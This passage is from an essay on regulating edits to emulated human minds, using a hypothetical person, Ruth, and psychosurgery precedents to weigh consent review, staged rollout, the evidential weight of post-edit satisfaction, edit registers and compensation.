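The copies could also share part of the review. The National Commission would have let a board give continuing approval of a surgeon's competence and plans for examining patients, while still reviewing each patient's diagnosis and consent. In the same way, one panel could judge the technical safety of the edit for all the copies, while individual interviews dealt with consent. The copies would need separate interviews because they would soon have different lives. After a month at Ruth's speed, they would have lived apart for more than eight years.

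Interviewing only a sample would not protect everyone. Suppose reviewers interviewed 300 copies at random and found no invalid consent. By the rule of three that Langley used for surgical risks, as many as 1% of the copies, or about 100 people, might still have given invalid consent.

Applying one edit to everyone also means that a single mistake can harm them all. Suppose each of 10,000 operations had an independent 1% risk of serious harm. About 100 patients would be harmed, and surgeons could learn from the early cases. If a single edit to 10,000 emulated people had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that seriously harmed everyone, the average number harmed would still be 100, but the actual number would be either 10,000 or zero. The firm should therefore edit a few volunteers first and let outsiders examine them before editing larger groups. The pauses between groups would have to be long enough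 for slow changes in character to appear.

Emulated reviewers could work at Ruth's speed, but 10,000 copies of one reviewer would share the same blind spots, and whoever ran the reviewers could edit them too.

### What satisfaction after an edit can prove

After the edit, Ruth would probably say she was delighted whether the firm had removed a pointless torment or a well-founded fear of being killed.

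Suppose reviewers initially think an edit is equally likely to be good or bad for Ruth. They expect 95% of people to be satisfied after a good edit and 90% after a bad one. Ruth's satisfaction should then raise their confidence that the edit was good from 50% to only about 51%.

Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft that Schwitzgebel and Garza devised. Its makers give it values that lead it to fly joyfully into the Sun to collect data. Its joy is evidence that the makers did what they intended, but not that they treated it well.

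Ruth's testimony would still be useful on narrower questions, such as whether the dread had gone or whether she had new symptoms. The firm could also check her brain activity in far more detail than doctors can. Wong and colleagues note that most measures of psychiatric states are subjective and do not match the timescale of brain recordings. With complete recordings of Ruth, the firm might confirm that her fear had disappeared, but it could not establish from them whether she had been right to be afraid.

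The firm's record would be better evidence of that. If it pauses Ruth fifty times a year and each restart has a 99.7% chance of working, the chance that it will fail to restart her at some point during the year is about 14% (1 − 0.997^50). A regulator who knew this should make the firm fix its restart process before letting it change her feelings about being paused. If the firm had paused people 100,000 times and always restarted them, her dread would look more like a phobia, and her later satisfaction would deserve more trust.

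Before the edit, an examiner should also ask Ruth what she would count as a loss. She might say that she still wants to insist on a restart date and say goodbye to her friends before each pause. If she did neither after the edit, it would have removed more than her dread, even if she was pleased with the result.

### Logs, saved copies and compensation

A register of edits could contain much more than the register of operations the National Commission wanted. It could list every setting the firm changed, who ordered the change, what the firm told Ruth and how often it asked her. The firm would have to deposit this record with an outside body before the edit, because the firm could rewrite a log kept on its own computers.

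A saved copy would be better evidence of Ruth's earlier values. An investigator could wake the earlier Ruth and ask her, whereas Norway had to judge lobotomies decades later from hospital files. But a register of saved copies would be a store of paused people, who would have dreaded being paused. Waking one as a witness would also create a person who needed somewhere to live after the hearing.

A list of changed settings avoids most of this difficulty. It is not itself a person, and an engineer could use it to try to reverse the edit. But it would not show how Ruth would have answered a question nobody asked her before the edit, so the register should also include a recorded interview about what she cared about.

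Like Ana, the edited Ruth might see no reason to claim compensation. An unedited copy might be outraged on her behalf, but would not have suffered the edit herself. A public official with access to the register should therefore be able to bring a claim for everyone the firm edited without valid approval.

A flat payment like Norway's would spare claimants from proving fault or harm, and even a modest sum for each invalid edit would be a strong deterrent if an operator had made 10,000 of them. But if the law also followed Norway and paid nothing for the dead, the operator could save money by deleting the people it had wronged, so claims would have to survive deletion.

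Any money would also have to reach Ruth. Bradley and Saad argue that paying wages into an account for Emma would not make her treatment fair, partly because she could not readily use the money. Guaranteed time on computers the firm did not control might be worth more to Ruth than cash.

### Whether psychosurgery is the wrong precedent

Psychosurgery may be a poor guide to regulating edits of emulated people because it was never a practical means of controlling large numbers of people. In material collected by the National Commission, Frank Ervin of the Boston group argued that surgery was hard to perform secretly or widely because it needed elaborate procedures, equipment and staff. Willard Gaylin, president of the Hastings Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that anyone plotting to take over the country would find television, schools and drugs cheaper and more convenient.

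If they were right, the difficulty of surgery prevented much of the potential abuse, and review boards had to deal only with the few remaining cases. An operator who could edit thousands of people with one command would face no such difficulty. This is a serious objection to copying the old procedures unchanged. The law would need to add practical barriers, such as a limit on how many people a firm may edit in a month, or a requirement that an outside body hold the editing tools. But the reason for distrusting Ruth's consent does not depend on how many other people the firm wants to edit.

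A medical precedent may also fit the problem poorly. Review boards assess a proposed treatment for a patient's symptom, but Ruth's problem is that a firm can switch her off. Bradley and Saad compare paying Emma to paying slaves or prisoners, who may be better off paid than unpaid but are still exploited. On this view, lawmakers should look to the abolition of slavery and to labour law, because a board that approves humane edits could make an unjust arrangement look respectable.

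This objection is right that giving Ruth secure control over whether she runs should come first, because it would do more for her than any review board. But Kaimowitz was also a case about power. Rules about edits would still be needed even if emulated people had secure control, because free emulated people might still want to change themselves, and some would meet careless engineers or lack the capacity to decide.

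The old rules also have a weak record. Oregon's board approved one operation in eight years, and the US government never fully implemented the National Commission's system. Nobody has shown that patients did better under any of these rules than similar patients did without them. Lawmakers should therefore treat the rules as a source of arguments and known mistakes, and test any new system before relying on it.

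Chandler and colleagues warn that laws about changing technologies can become obsolete and that badly designed ones can impede useful work. Legislators writing today would probably guess wrong about how engineers will edit an emulated brain, so they should leave the technical details until later. But they should settle who controls an emulated person's computers and who may approve edits before any firm depends on edited workers, because thousands of those workers might then sincerely testify that they need no protection.
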